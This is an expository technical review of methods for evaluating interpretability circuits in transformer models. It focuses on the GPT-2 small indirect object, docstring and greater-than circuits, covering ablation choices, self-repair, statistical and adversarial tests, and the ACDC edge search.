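Wang and colleagues explain the need for completeness using a model with two identical, separate sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, working in parallel. Either one is enough to produce the answer. Suppose the logit difference is 4 when at least one works and 0 when neither does.

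| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness gap | Circuit after removing C₁ | Model after removing C₁ | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ alone | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C₁ and C₂ | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A circuit containing only C₁ is perfectly faithful, although it omits C₂, the other half of what the model uses. Removing C₁ from both the circuit and the model exposes the omission, because the model still has C₂ and the circuit has nothing left.

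The same example shows why the minimality test needs the set K. Removing one head of C₁ from the complete circuit doesn't change the logit difference, because C₂ still works. Someone who removed heads one at a time would conclude that every head in both sub-circuits was unnecessary. But if we first remove C₂ as the set K, removing a head of C₁ takes the logit difference from 4 to 0.

Completeness is much harder to meet than minimality because it must hold for every subset K of the circuit, and a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Minimality needs only one favourable K for each head.

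### How the 26 heads score

The circuit's logit difference is 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of it. A table in Wang and colleagues' appendix gives 2.62 for the same intact circuit, or 74%, so the 87% figure should be treated as approximate.

*Interpretability in the Wild* compares its circuit with a "naive" circuit of 13 heads: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, the two previous token heads, the two clearest induction heads and the two clearest duplicate token heads. The naive circuit leaves out the negative, backup and fuzzy heads. Its logit difference is within 0.1 of the full model's, or about 97% of it, so it scores better on faithfulness than the full circuit, which has twice as many heads.

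The negative name movers explain much of this. When Wang and colleagues removed both from the 26 heads, the logit difference rose from 2.62 to 4.07, which is above the full model's. Choosing heads only to maximise the score would therefore leave out heads that the model uses. The same thing happens in larger circuits. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the three criteria to the heads that let a model pick up a labelling rule from examples in its prompt. A set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin for the right label. A set of 189 did better than the intact model, because many of the late heads outside the set reduce the margin.

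Completeness separates the two indirect object circuits, though only up to a point. Wang and colleagues chose the sets K in three ways:

- ten subsets at random;
- each class of heads as a whole;
- a greedy search, which repeatedly drew ten of the remaining heads at random and added the one with the largest effect.

The 26 heads did well on the random subsets and the classes, with small gaps every time. The naive circuit did badly on both because the model kept performing after removals that severely impaired the circuit. Both circuits failed the greedy search by similar amounts. For the 26 heads, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference.

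The sets that the search found do not point to any particular missing part. One contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, and the others were similarly mixed. The better results are less independent than they look. One of the class-wise tests removes exactly the name movers, and Wang and colleagues had added the eight backup heads because those heads mattered once the name movers were gone.

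Every head passed the minimality test, in the sense that removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's 3.56 in some setting. The settings vary a lot:

| Head | Heads removed first | Logit difference before and after removing the head |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | the other two duplicate token heads | 1.90 → 0.60 |
| 5.5 | the other three induction heads | 2.12 → 0.97 |
| 5.8 | both negative name movers | 4.07 → 3.83 |
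| 9.6 | the other two name movers | 1.91 → 2.11 |
| 9.0 | all other name movers, including backup and negative heads | 0.45 → 0.41 |

The case for head 0.1 is strong, but the case for 9.0 rests on a difference of 0.04 logits in a circuit that has already lost most of its function. Head 9.6 passes even though removing it improves the circuit in that setting, because the criterion counts changes in either direction. Passing the minimality test therefore shows that a head has some effect, but that effect may be tiny or may work against the answer.

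Wang and colleagues also offer the sentences that repeat both names as evidence, because they had used their account to predict that the model would struggle with them. These sentences raised the error rate to 23% and cut the average logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23. But the result is only weak evidence about these 26 heads in particular, because anyone who had guessed that the model relies on repetition could have written the same sentences. Wang and colleagues concede that people could have found such examples without the circuit.

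### Heads that stand in for one another

GPT-2 small comes close to the idealised case of two parallel sub-circuits. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference on their prompts by only 0.28 from a baseline of 2.57. Removing the name movers and the eight backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. A head's importance therefore depends on which other heads are still working.

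Gong and colleagues prove that no amount of care with single heads solves this. They construct a backup head and an irrelevant head that look identical in the intact model. The two have the same activation, the same influence on the output for small changes, and no effect when ablated alone. Only after the main heads are gone does the backup make a difference. Their own method measures exactly that change. With S for the main heads and u for a candidate,

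score of u = size of u's ablation effect with S removed − size of u's ablation effect with S present

When S was the three name movers, this score ranked a documented backup head above another head 94% of the time. The best method that looked only at the intact model managed 67%. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are removed and not just on the amount of damage. Adding the highest-scoring heads to a circuit that lacked them reduced its completeness gap from 0.47 to 0.24. The researcher has to supply S, so the method cannot find a circuit on its own.

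This kind of compensation, usually called self-repair, also occurs on other tasks and in models other than GPT-2 small. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers of a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed 1,209 factual statements. When they ablated middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in the correct answer's logit. Google DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, which adds to the evidence that dropout is not the cause.

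McGrath and colleagues distinguish two ways an ablation can appear harmless. Another component may take over the ablated component's work, or a component that was opposing the ablated one may stop doing so. The earlier two-component example shows the second case at w = −1, where removing A changes nothing even though B was not a backup for A.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text, in models of several families. They compare the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to that logit:

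self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was partial on average and varied enormously from token to token, and ablation sometimes left the logit higher than before. Normalisation alone restored around 30% of a head's direct effect. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies what is left, even if no other component changes its output.

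Rushing and Nanda think circuit analysis still works in most cases despite this. A few heads matter far more than the rest, and a very important head still looks important when its measured effect is halved. They worry about borderline heads, which can end up on the wrong side of a cut-off. Several of the backup heads in the indirect object circuit are borderline. Rushing and Nanda also report that these heads move names in other text without any ablation, so "backup" describes what they do on one type of sentence.

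The most recent disagreement is over whether backup heads switch on at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of what looks like self-repair was already present as opposition in the intact model. Instead of deleting a component's signal, they varied it in steps. At a dose λ of 1 the component has its normal value, at −1 it has its value on a partner prompt with the opposite answer, and at 0 it is halfway between. They then measured the contribution of each later component r at each dose:

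contribution of r = own part + γ × λ

A component that switched on only when the signal was gone would stay flat as the signal weakened and then jump. The dose experiment instead found mostly straight-line responses in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could test followed the same linear law, all with a negative γ, meaning that each contributes less the stronger the signal from earlier heads. Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant, but they compare only two states, with and without the name movers, and a steady slope would produce the same growth in importance. The dose experiment is better evidence on this point, at least for those seven heads.

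Some opposition between components is normal. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer partly undoes what the previous one wrote, even without ablation. GPT-2 is one of the two exceptions, so this pattern does not explain the behaviour of the indirect object circuit.

### Turning the criteria into statistical tests

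Since nobody can check 67 million subsets, *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) replaces the completeness test with a single experiment, which removes the entire circuit and measures how well the rest of the model does. This amounts to checking completeness for one subset, K = C. In the example with two sub-circuits, removing C₁ leaves C₂ working at full strength, which shows that C₁ is incomplete.

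Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, made this and the other criteria into statistical tests. One difference from the original evaluation matters for reading their results. They ran each circuit as a list of edges, so the tests also cut connections between heads that both belong to the circuit. A failure may therefore be the fault of the wiring and not of the heads. They used three strict tests:

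- Equivalence: the circuit should beat the full model on about half of the inputs, between 40% and 60%.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score on an input should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score on it.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge that the researchers added at random. They build the comparison by attaching a random path to the circuit and cutting one of its new edges.

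| Circuit | Inputs on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 3% | fails | passes | passes |
| Indirect object | 24% | fails | fails | fails |
| Greater-than | 7% | fails | fails | fails |
| Docstring | 10% | fails | fails | passes |

Two further circuits, which a compiler had built into transformers from short programs, passed every test. The equivalence test is harsh, though, because it does not account for the size of a shortfall. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every input would fail it completely. The induction circuit passes the independence test because the test found no relationship, but with only 40 text sequences it could have missed one. Shi and colleagues did not study how often the test misses one. Their appendix also contradicts the main result for the docstring circuit, reporting that fewer than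 half of its edges stand out from random ones.

Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones, a less strict test. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. Removing any of the four manually identified circuits did more damage than removing equally many random edges from the rest of the model. The circuits are clearly better than arbitrary subsets, but they include a good deal that the task does not need. About 20% of the edges in the indirect object circuit and about 50% in the greater-than circuit could be deleted with little loss.

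For both of the GPT-2 small circuits, replacing the whole model's activations with those from a corrupted prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's activations. This result counts against judging a circuit by how much damage its removal does. The effect disappeared when Shi and colleagues replaced the activations with zeros instead, which suggests that it comes from the substituted values.

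### Looking for the worst input

All of these scores are averages or counts over a dataset, and an average can hide inputs on which a circuit fails badly. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for such inputs. For each task, they took 1,000 real prompts and 1,000 corrupted prompts and ran the circuit on all one million pairs, taking the replacement values from the corrupted prompt. Like Shi and colleagues, they ran the circuits as lists of edges. They measured the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's next-token probabilities, which is 0 when the two agree exactly.

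| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst pair | Average with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 |

The worst case for the indirect object circuit was an ordinary prompt: "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model predicted "Tiffany" with near certainty. The circuit's top three predictions were "them", "the" and "Daniel", and it gave "Tiffany" a probability of less than one in a million. The name "Daniel" appeared in the corrupted prompt, so some of this failure comes from information that the ablation inserted.

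The divergence also covers the whole vocabulary, so unlike the logit difference it penalises a circuit for preferring "them" to both names.

Several of the worst sentences involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. However, their dataset had only eight objects to compare. For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted function. That function had a parameter called "file", which the circuit often predicted even though the real prompt did not contain it.

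This test is arguably too adversarial, because it lets a sentence about a basketball receive values from a sentence about a drink in a different place. The original tests of these circuits used corrupted prompts that differed only in the names or numbers that mattered. The last column of the table shows how much smaller the average gap is with prompts matched this way. The extreme failures remained, however. The worst pair for the indirect object circuit was more than 15 standard deviations above the average, and in such cases the circuit repeated the subject or took a name from the corrupted prompt.

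The greater-than circuit was the most robust. Even on its ten worst pairs, its most likely year was the same as the model's. These pairs mostly involved start years such as 94, after which few years are valid, so values from a prompt with the year 01 do the most harm. However, the circuit had performed slightly worse than the model on 93% of inputs in the equivalence test, and half of its edges were unnecessary.

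### What a passing set shows about connections

A head-level test gives some evidence about connections. Ablating a head cuts all its outgoing connections, so the faithfulness test of the 26 heads cuts every connection that starts at one of the other 118. GPT-2 small has 28,512 connections between heads, and only 885 of them join two heads in the circuit. The 87% score therefore shows that the model can do most of the task with the other 27,627 cut at the same time. The intact model may still use some of those connections, so the circuit can be sufficient without being complete, as in the example of C₁ and C₂.

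The score gives no detail about the remaining 885 connections, because the test leaves all of them open, along with every route through the MLP layers. The completeness test gives none either, because the circuit and the model contain the same connections among these heads.

Removing heads in combination can reveal that they interact. In the two-component example with w = 0, removing A lowers the output by 2 and removing B lowers it by 3, which adds up to the full output of 5. At w = 1, the drops are 4 and 5, which add up to more than the full output of 7 because part of A's contribution passes through B. But two heads that pass no information to each other can also have effects that do not add up, if a later component reads both and responds to them jointly. The 1.9-fold damage from removing the name movers together with their backups shows that the two groups depend on each other in some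 way, but not which head reads from which, or through which of its inputs.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested automatically found circuits for copying in five Pythia models. A circuit's accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the source-level test than in a test that kept only the connections the search had selected. In the most extreme cases, nearly all of the apparent success therefore came from connections outside the proposed circuit.

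## Tests of a set of edges: hand-drawn connections cut one by one

A circuit diagram with arrows implies that the model can perform the task without the connections the diagram leaves out. The published scores for two of the best-known circuits did not test whether this was true. Miller and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues, for the indirect object circuit, and Heimersheim and Janiak, for the docstring circuit, specified connections and token positions but scored their circuits by ablating whole heads.

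### How researchers found each circuit and how they scored it

| Circuit | Evidence for the connections | What the scoring test replaced | Replacement value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | path patching | all heads, except the 26 at their listed tokens | average over control sentences |
| Docstring | patching at chosen tokens, attention patterns | all heads outside the circuit, at every token | value from another prompt |
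| Greater-than | path patching | all paths outside the diagram | value from a prompt with the year 01 |
| Induction, two-layer model | attention patterns | excluded paths into the induction heads | value from another text |

The researchers scored the greater-than and induction circuits by cutting connections, so those scores are direct evidence about the proposed connections. For the other two circuits, the evidence for the connections comes from a different kind of experiment than the score does.

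Miller and colleagues break any such test into six choices: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, what value to substitute, which token positions to intervene at, whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. They compared seven published studies, and no two had made the same six choices. They think a circuit specified as a set of edges should be tested by ablating edges, and that if the circuit specifies token positions, the test should take them into account. For the other four choices, they see no clearly correct option.

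Testing a hand-drawn circuit edge by edge requires a list of edges, but the indirect object diagram shows arrows between classes of heads. Conmy and colleagues used a list of 1,041 edges, about 3% of the model's connections. They warn that such lists probably include some edges that do nothing and omit others that matter more, since the people who found the circuits often reported the limits of their own understanding. A poor result on an edge-level test may therefore come from errors in converting the diagram to a list.

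### Rescoring the indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues got their 87% using one combination of the six choices. Miller and colleagues kept the same measure, the percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers, and varied the rest of the method.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | much higher |
| Use the value from one control sentence instead of an average | lower |
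| Ignore the token positions | lower |
| Average over more control sentences | steadily higher |
| Use only sentences that name the subject first | higher than with the indirect object first |
| Take a percentage for each sentence, then average | much higher |

The version of the test closest to what Wang and colleagues proposed ablates edges and treats token positions separately. Its median score is well over 100%, so the circuit as drawn favors "Mary" over "John" more strongly than GPT-2 small does. As in the two-component example with w = −1, a score above 100% means that the test has cut something that works against the answer.

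Miller and colleagues do not trace the excess to particular connections, but the work on copy suppression suggests a candidate. The negative name movers lower the score of "Mary" because the name movers have just raised it, yet the original diagram has no arrow from the name movers to the negative ones. An edge-level test would therefore give the negative heads the name movers' output from a control sentence with unrelated names, and they should suppress "Mary" less. A head-level test keeps this connection intact and so preserves the suppression. If this explanation is right, adding the missing arrow would remove much of the excess and bring the score down towards 100%.

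The replacement value matters because a value from a single control sentence carries one particular set of wrong names into the later heads, while an average over many sentences blurs the names together. This would also explain why the score rises steadily with the number of control sentences, since a value from one sentence is an average over a set of one. Wang and colleagues used about seven control sentences per template. The gap between the two kinds of replacement was statistically clear when Miller and colleagues ablated heads (p = 0.00001) but not when they ablated edges.

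The effect of averaging is pure arithmetic. With LD for the logit difference, there are two ways to summarise many sentences:

ratio of averages = average(LD of circuit) / average(LD of model)

average of ratios = average( LD of circuit / LD of model )

Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages, dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 6 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 5 and 1. The ratio of averages is 3 / 3.05, or 98%. The average of the two separate ratios, 83% and 1,000%, is 542%. A few sentences on which the model's logit difference is near zero can dominate the average of ratios, and Miller and colleagues found sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

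The steadier summary does not solve the problem, because the scores also vary widely on ordinary sentences, where the middle half of them spans up to 50 percentage points. A circuit can therefore match the model on average by overshooting on some sentences and falling short on others. Miller and colleagues argue that a good description of a mechanism should have low variance as well as a good average, and that Wang and colleagues' account does not explain why the scores vary so much. They also think Wang and colleagues would have trusted the circuit less, and might have chosen different edges, if they had started with a test that showed scores above 100% or below zero.

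### Rescoring the docstring circuit

Heimersheim and Janiak tested their eight heads by replacing all the others with values from other prompts, and the circuit chose the right argument 42% of the time. When Miller and colleagues cut edges instead, the circuit did worse than in the original kind of test if they put in values from other prompts, and significantly better if they put in averages. A team that had run only the edge test with averages would have had much more confidence in the same diagram than a team that had run only the edge test with values from other prompts.

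The control prompts have the same form as the real ones but entirely different argument names, so each replacement taken from them introduces a specific wrong argument. The argument mover heads work by finding a name and copying it, so they can easily copy the wrong one.

Keeping edges or whole heads only at their specified token positions also had a large effect, but it produced low scores for docstrings, the opposite of its effect on the indirect object circuit. Miller and colleagues conclude that the listed heads contribute significantly at tokens where Heimersheim and Janiak gave them no role. The diagram is therefore incomplete, which the original 42% result could not show because all eight heads ran normally at every token in that test. The probability of the right argument also varied widely from prompt to prompt.

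### The replacement value decides which edges belong

Nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2 small, so a disagreement between two tests could always be due to an error in the proposed circuit. Miller and colleagues removed this uncertainty by using a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a short program. The model, called X-Proportion, outputs at each token the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Given y, x, z, x, w, it should output 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

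The model has two layers with one head each, but it uses only the first MLP layer and the second head, 1.0. The MLP layer reads the characters and passes its result to head 1.0. The head also reads directly from the input, but according to the program it takes only each token's position from there, which it needs to average over the right tokens.

Whether the direct edge from the input to head 1.0 belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation. Resampling the edge from another prompt keeps the output correct, because the position information is the same in every prompt, so the edge is unnecessary by this test. Setting the edge to zero removes the position information and breaks the model, which makes the edge essential under zero ablation. Both results are correct, and no further experiment on the model would decide between them, because resampling takes the position of each token as given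 and zeroing doesn't.

Conmy and colleagues counted this edge as part of the true circuit when they tested search methods that use resample ablation, and the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit to match the ablation, the same methods recovered it perfectly.

The same choice arises in the indirect object task. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the researcher wants the circuit to include the parts of the model that determine that a name should come next, and mean ablation if the researcher takes that as given and wants to know how the model picks the name.

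A resampled value can also push the model towards a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues show this with a circuit from a larger model, Pythia 2.8B, which recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When all the model's activations are replaced with averages, it answers correctly about a third of the time, which is the chance rate. When they are replaced with values from an athlete in a different sport, it is never correct, because those values are good evidence for the wrong sport. The circuit on its own also scores 0% with values from the other athlete, and much better with averages. The researchers who found it only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the score does not refute them, but it shows that a circuit's score can depend heavily on whether the replacement values favour a wrong answer.

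Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, take the position that only zero ablation is strict enough. On their view, a circuit should be able to do the task alone, with every other connection sending nothing. They tested GPT-2 small on 1,280 indirect object prompts, all of which named the subject first, and scored how often the right name beat the wrong one:

| Circuit | Share of the model's edges | Right name preferred |
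|---|---|---|
| Selected by resampling (Conmy and colleagues' method) | 2.45% | 51.6% |
| Selected by training with the other edges at zero | 2.97% | 100% |

The first circuit does no better than chance. Yu and colleagues conclude that the established indirect object circuit is not faithful, but the experiment doesn't support this. The circuit they ran came from an automatic search, and they treat it as equivalent to the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found by hand. The searched circuit was also bound to do badly, since resampling during the search gives no reason to keep edges like the position edge in X-Proportion, and a test that uses zeros then deletes them. The result does show that the searched circuit lacks something the model needs to run alone. The circuits that Yu and colleagues trained hint at what this might be, since they keep all twelve MLP layers and more early-layer heads.

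Their second argument concerns leakage. They compared what each edge carries on a clean prompt with what it carries after an ablation. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.996 when the replacement values came from the corrupted prompt, 0.943 when they were averages, and 0.597 when they came from a completely different sentence. They infer that edges "cut" by patching still transmit much of the task's information. But the similarity of two vectors is little evidence of which information they share. If an experimenter replaces every edge with its value on a control sentence, the model produces exactly the answer it gives to the control sentence and has no information about Mary, however similar the vectors are. Information common to both sentences does survive, such as the fact that a name comes next, but researchers who patch usually want to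 keep that.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the two standards different names, using "circuit" for a part of the model that matters causally and "sheaf" for one that can also perform the task alone. The paper adds that Wang and colleagues drew the model as a different graph from the one that later edge searches use, which is another reason not to apply a score from one to the other.

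### When cutting more connections lowers the score

For the indirect object circuit, a test of edges gave a higher score than a test of whole heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found the reverse for a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model should produce the target. In the control prompt, random words replace the repeated five. The researchers ran an automatic search on prompts made of words from different frequency ranges, from common to rare, and took the edges it selected under every condition as a shared core.

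This core was scored by how often the model's top prediction was the right word. Accuracy was between 0.51 and 0.99, depending on the model, in a source-level test, and between 0.12 and 0.62 in an edge-level test, which keeps only the core edges. The gap between the two tests grew from 0.22 in the smallest model to 0.85 in the largest, where the core scored about 0.97 in the source-level test and 0.12 in the edge-level test.

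The core is an incomplete circuit, and the complete ones did much better. In every model with at least 160 million parameters, each complete circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy at the edge level, so cutting edges does not inevitably produce low scores. The core lacks connections that the copying needs. Many of them start from components that already send another core edge, so the source-level test reopens them and hides the omission. Adding the edges that the search had selected in at least three of the five conditions restored at least 99% of the lost accuracy in the larger models.

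A head-level test of a hand-found circuit likewise fails to detect missing edges, so erasing half the arrows between heads in the indirect object circuit would not change the 87% result.

Both studies compare the same two kinds of test, so it may seem odd that they got opposite results. Much of the explanation is probably in the measure. A logit difference compares two names, while accuracy in the copying task requires the right word to beat every other word in the vocabulary. Suppose that cutting the unlisted edges of an indirect object circuit changes three logits as follows:

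| | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | Logit difference | Top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 15 | 12 | 14 | 3 | "Mary" |
| Circuit with other edges cut | 12 | 7 | 13 | 5 | "the" |

The circuit recovers 167% of the logit difference but gets the answer wrong. The cuts lowered the logit for "John" more than the logit for "Mary", which raised the logit difference, but they also removed whatever made the model produce a name. The circuit's failure on uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's sentence about Tiffany and the basketball is a real example.

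The measure is unlikely to be the only cause. The copying experiment used resampled values, while the indirect object scores were highest with averages, and the core was known to be incomplete. The docstring results also show that the replacement value can determine whether the score rises or falls, even when every test measures accuracy. Cutting edges gave a lower score than the original test when the replacements were values from other prompts, and a higher score when they were averages.

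In both studies, however, cutting the unlisted connections changed the output of the listed ones, and a score of 150% is as far from the model's as a score of 50%.

### Connections at particular tokens

Token positions affected the scores of both circuits that Miller and colleagues retested. In the standard graph, an edge has no position, so the edge from head 4.11 to the key of head 5.5 is either open at every token or cut at every token. Wang and colleagues instead assigned each head to one of five single-token roles that all their templates share: the indirect object, the first mention of the subject, the word after it, the second mention of the subject, and the last token.

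The pair of prompts determines how much a test without positions covers. In the copying experiment, the clean and control prompts are identical up to the repeated words. A transformer's activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so resampling an edge before the repetition replaces a value with itself. The same happens with the greater-than prompts, which share the opening "The war lasted from the year 17" and first differ at the next token, "32" or "01". An edge may appear unnecessary at early tokens only because the test never changed its value there.

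*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* measured how much information is lost by combining token positions. It used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, instead of doing a separate run for each edge. Adding these estimates across tokens can give misleading results.

- Effects can cancel. An edge with an effect of 100 at one token and −100 at another has a total of zero and looks useless.
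- Small effects can add up. An edge that scores 1.5 at each of two tokens gets 3 and outranks an edge that scores 2 at one token and nothing at the other, although the second has the largest single effect.

To see how often cancellation matters, they ranked the edges twice, once letting opposite signs cancel across tokens and once adding absolute values. The two rankings disagreed on 17.1% of the top 1% of edges. Repeating one ranking method on different samples of prompts changed only 3.9%, so the difference is well beyond noise. For small effects that add up, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%. Among the top 10% of edges, the disagreement was about 12% in both comparisons.

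On the greater-than task, circuits that distinguish positions were as faithful as circuits that don't, but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. This is partly because a circuit without positions must include an edge at every token to include it at one. But the difference also suggests that the extra copies of these edges do little, as one would expect if heads do different jobs at different tokens, like head 1.4 in the docstring model.

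The researchers also criticize how people had drawn connections between tokens by hand. In their account, people looked at attention patterns and connected two heads if one attended strongly to the place where the other wrote. They object that this is slow, open to human bias, and weak as evidence, because strong attention doesn't always have a causal effect on the output. The criticism is only partly fair to Wang and colleagues, who used path patching to find which heads feed which inputs and relied on attention mainly to interpret the heads. It applies better to the docstring circuit, where attention patterns were part of the evidence that head 0.2 marks which names follow a ":param".

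For prompts that don't line up token by token, *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* divides each prompt into labelled spans and treats each span as one position, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another count as the same position. The choice of span boundaries can affect the result. For the greater-than prompts, the researchers separated the first two digits of the start year from the last two. A language model that divided the prompts without any information about which tokens GPT-2 relied on put all four digits in one span, and the small circuits built on its division were less faithful. The task is to compare the last two digits, so this division merged the token that matters most with its neighbour.

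### Checking the named connections

A score for a whole circuit, high or low, does not identify the arrow responsible, and researchers also want to know whether the central connections in Wang and colleagues' explanation are real. Three of these name the input that the signal enters:

1. The S-inhibition heads feed the name movers' queries.
2. The duplicate token and induction heads feed the S-inhibition heads' values.
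3. The previous token heads feed the induction heads' keys.

Chen and colleagues checked these connections on indirect object prompts with the method from *Every Component Is a Lookup*, which divides credit without cutting any connections. They recorded how often the expected sending heads appeared and ranked those heads against the other earlier heads outside layer 0. For the input specified for each connection, every expected group had a median rank between first and third. The S-inhibition heads had a median rank of first for the name movers' queries, but only tenth for the keys.

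The more informative comparison is with control prompts in which no name repeats. A connection that handles the repetition should receive less credit on the controls. The table gives each sender's share of the total credit at the receiving heads, summed over their three inputs.

| Sender | Receiving heads | Share with a repeated name | Share without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 (S-inhibition) | name movers | 1.46% | 0.60% |
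| 3.0 (duplicate token) | S-inhibition heads | 4.39% | 0.21% |
| 5.5 (induction) | S-inhibition heads | 3.01% | 0.25% |
| 4.11 (previous token) | induction heads | 2.92% | 0.46% |
| 0.1 (duplicate token) | S-inhibition heads | 10.82% | 14.65% |

For the first four senders, the credit falls by 59% to 95%. This is good evidence that the connections carry something specific to the task, and the method shares no step with the path patching that first suggested them. Head 0.1, in the last row, instead contributes more to the S-inhibition heads when there is no repeated name for it to detect. It is one of the layer-0 components, which receive high credit on every prompt. Removing 0.1 from the circuit did a lot of damage in Wang and colleagues' tests, so the head matters, but credit alone cannot confirm what it sends to the S-inhibition heads.

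Credit can also go to connections that may not matter. Head 3.0 was among the contributors to the induction heads' queries in every case, with a median rank of first, and its overall share at those heads fell from 5.58% to 0.47% on the control prompts. By the table's standard, this connection looks task-specific, but it does not appear in Wang and colleagues' diagram, and they saw no significant effect when they patched into the induction heads' queries. The induction heads may receive the information without needing it on these sentences, because the query can match the key without it.

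The same method gives more mixed results for the greater-than circuit. Chen and colleagues checked four claims about which components feed which, each naming a group of components as the source. With layer 0 left out, the highest-ranked member of the group was always among the top four contributors, and MLP 8 was the largest contributor to MLP 9. But the six heads that Hanna and colleagues had listed as feeding MLP 8 ranked anywhere from second (head 5.5) to 31st (head 8.8) out of 60. MLP 8 ranked only 27th among the contributors to MLP 11, although the diagram connects them. This task had no matched control prompt, so Chen and colleagues could not check whether the high-ranking contributors were responding to the years or would have contributed on any sentence.

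## Automatic edge searches compared with hand-drawn circuits

In 2023 Conmy and colleagues automated the backward search that researchers had been doing by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), tests every edge separately, whereas the manual searches had patched connections in groups. They checked its results against the hand-drawn circuits, as much later work on automatic search does. That check needs an exact list of edges for each circuit, which the original researchers had mostly not written.

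### Cutting edges from the output backwards

ACDC needs a set of clean prompts, a set of corrupted ones, a graph of the model and a threshold τ. It works as follows:

1. Start with every edge in place and order the components from the output back to the input.
2. Take the next component and cut one of its incoming edges, so that it receives the sender's value on the corrupted prompt.
3. If the output changes by less than τ, leave the edge cut. Otherwise restore it.
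4. Do the same for the component's other incoming edges, then move on to the next component.

The change in step 3 is usually the increase in KL divergence from the full model's next-token probabilities:

change = KL(model, circuit without the edge) − KL(model, circuit so far)

ACDC keeps its earlier cuts in place, so it measures how much an edge matters given everything it has already removed. The order in which it tests edges can therefore affect the result, as Conmy and colleagues saw on the induction task. Wang and colleagues mostly measured each sender in an otherwise intact model. A researcher using ACDC still has to choose the task, the graph and the threshold, and then work out what the surviving components do.

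The cumulative cutting causes a predictable error when two components can stand in for each other. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer whose MLP layer computes

output = 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y)

from the outputs x and y of two heads. Both heads output 1, so the result is 1, and it is still 1 if either head drops to 0. ACDC cuts the first head it tests, because nothing changes, and keeps the second, because the output would now fall to 0. It returns half of the mechanism. GPT-2 small's backup heads pose the same problem.

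### What the search recovered

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 had already been found by hand, and they covered all five types of component in the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had traced. But Conmy and colleagues list 262 hand-found edges for this task, so the run recovered about a quarter of them.

On the indirect object task, using 50 sentences from a single template and a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC returned nine heads. All nine were among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified, and they were enough to do the task. They included name movers and S-inhibition heads, but the ACDC paper's appendix contradicts itself about whether they also included previous token heads. ACDC found the negative name movers only when the threshold was lowered to about 0.004. The circuit then had 443 edges and included heads that Wang and colleagues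 had not reported, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

The choice of measure partly explains why ACDC can miss negative heads. When Conmy and colleagues had ACDC maximise the logit difference, it found none of these heads at any threshold, because removing a head that lowers the logit difference counts as an improvement. KL divergence counts any change from the full model's output as damage, but removing the negative heads does little damage, so ACDC keeps them only at a strict threshold. A person who looks at both positive and negative effects sees these heads immediately.

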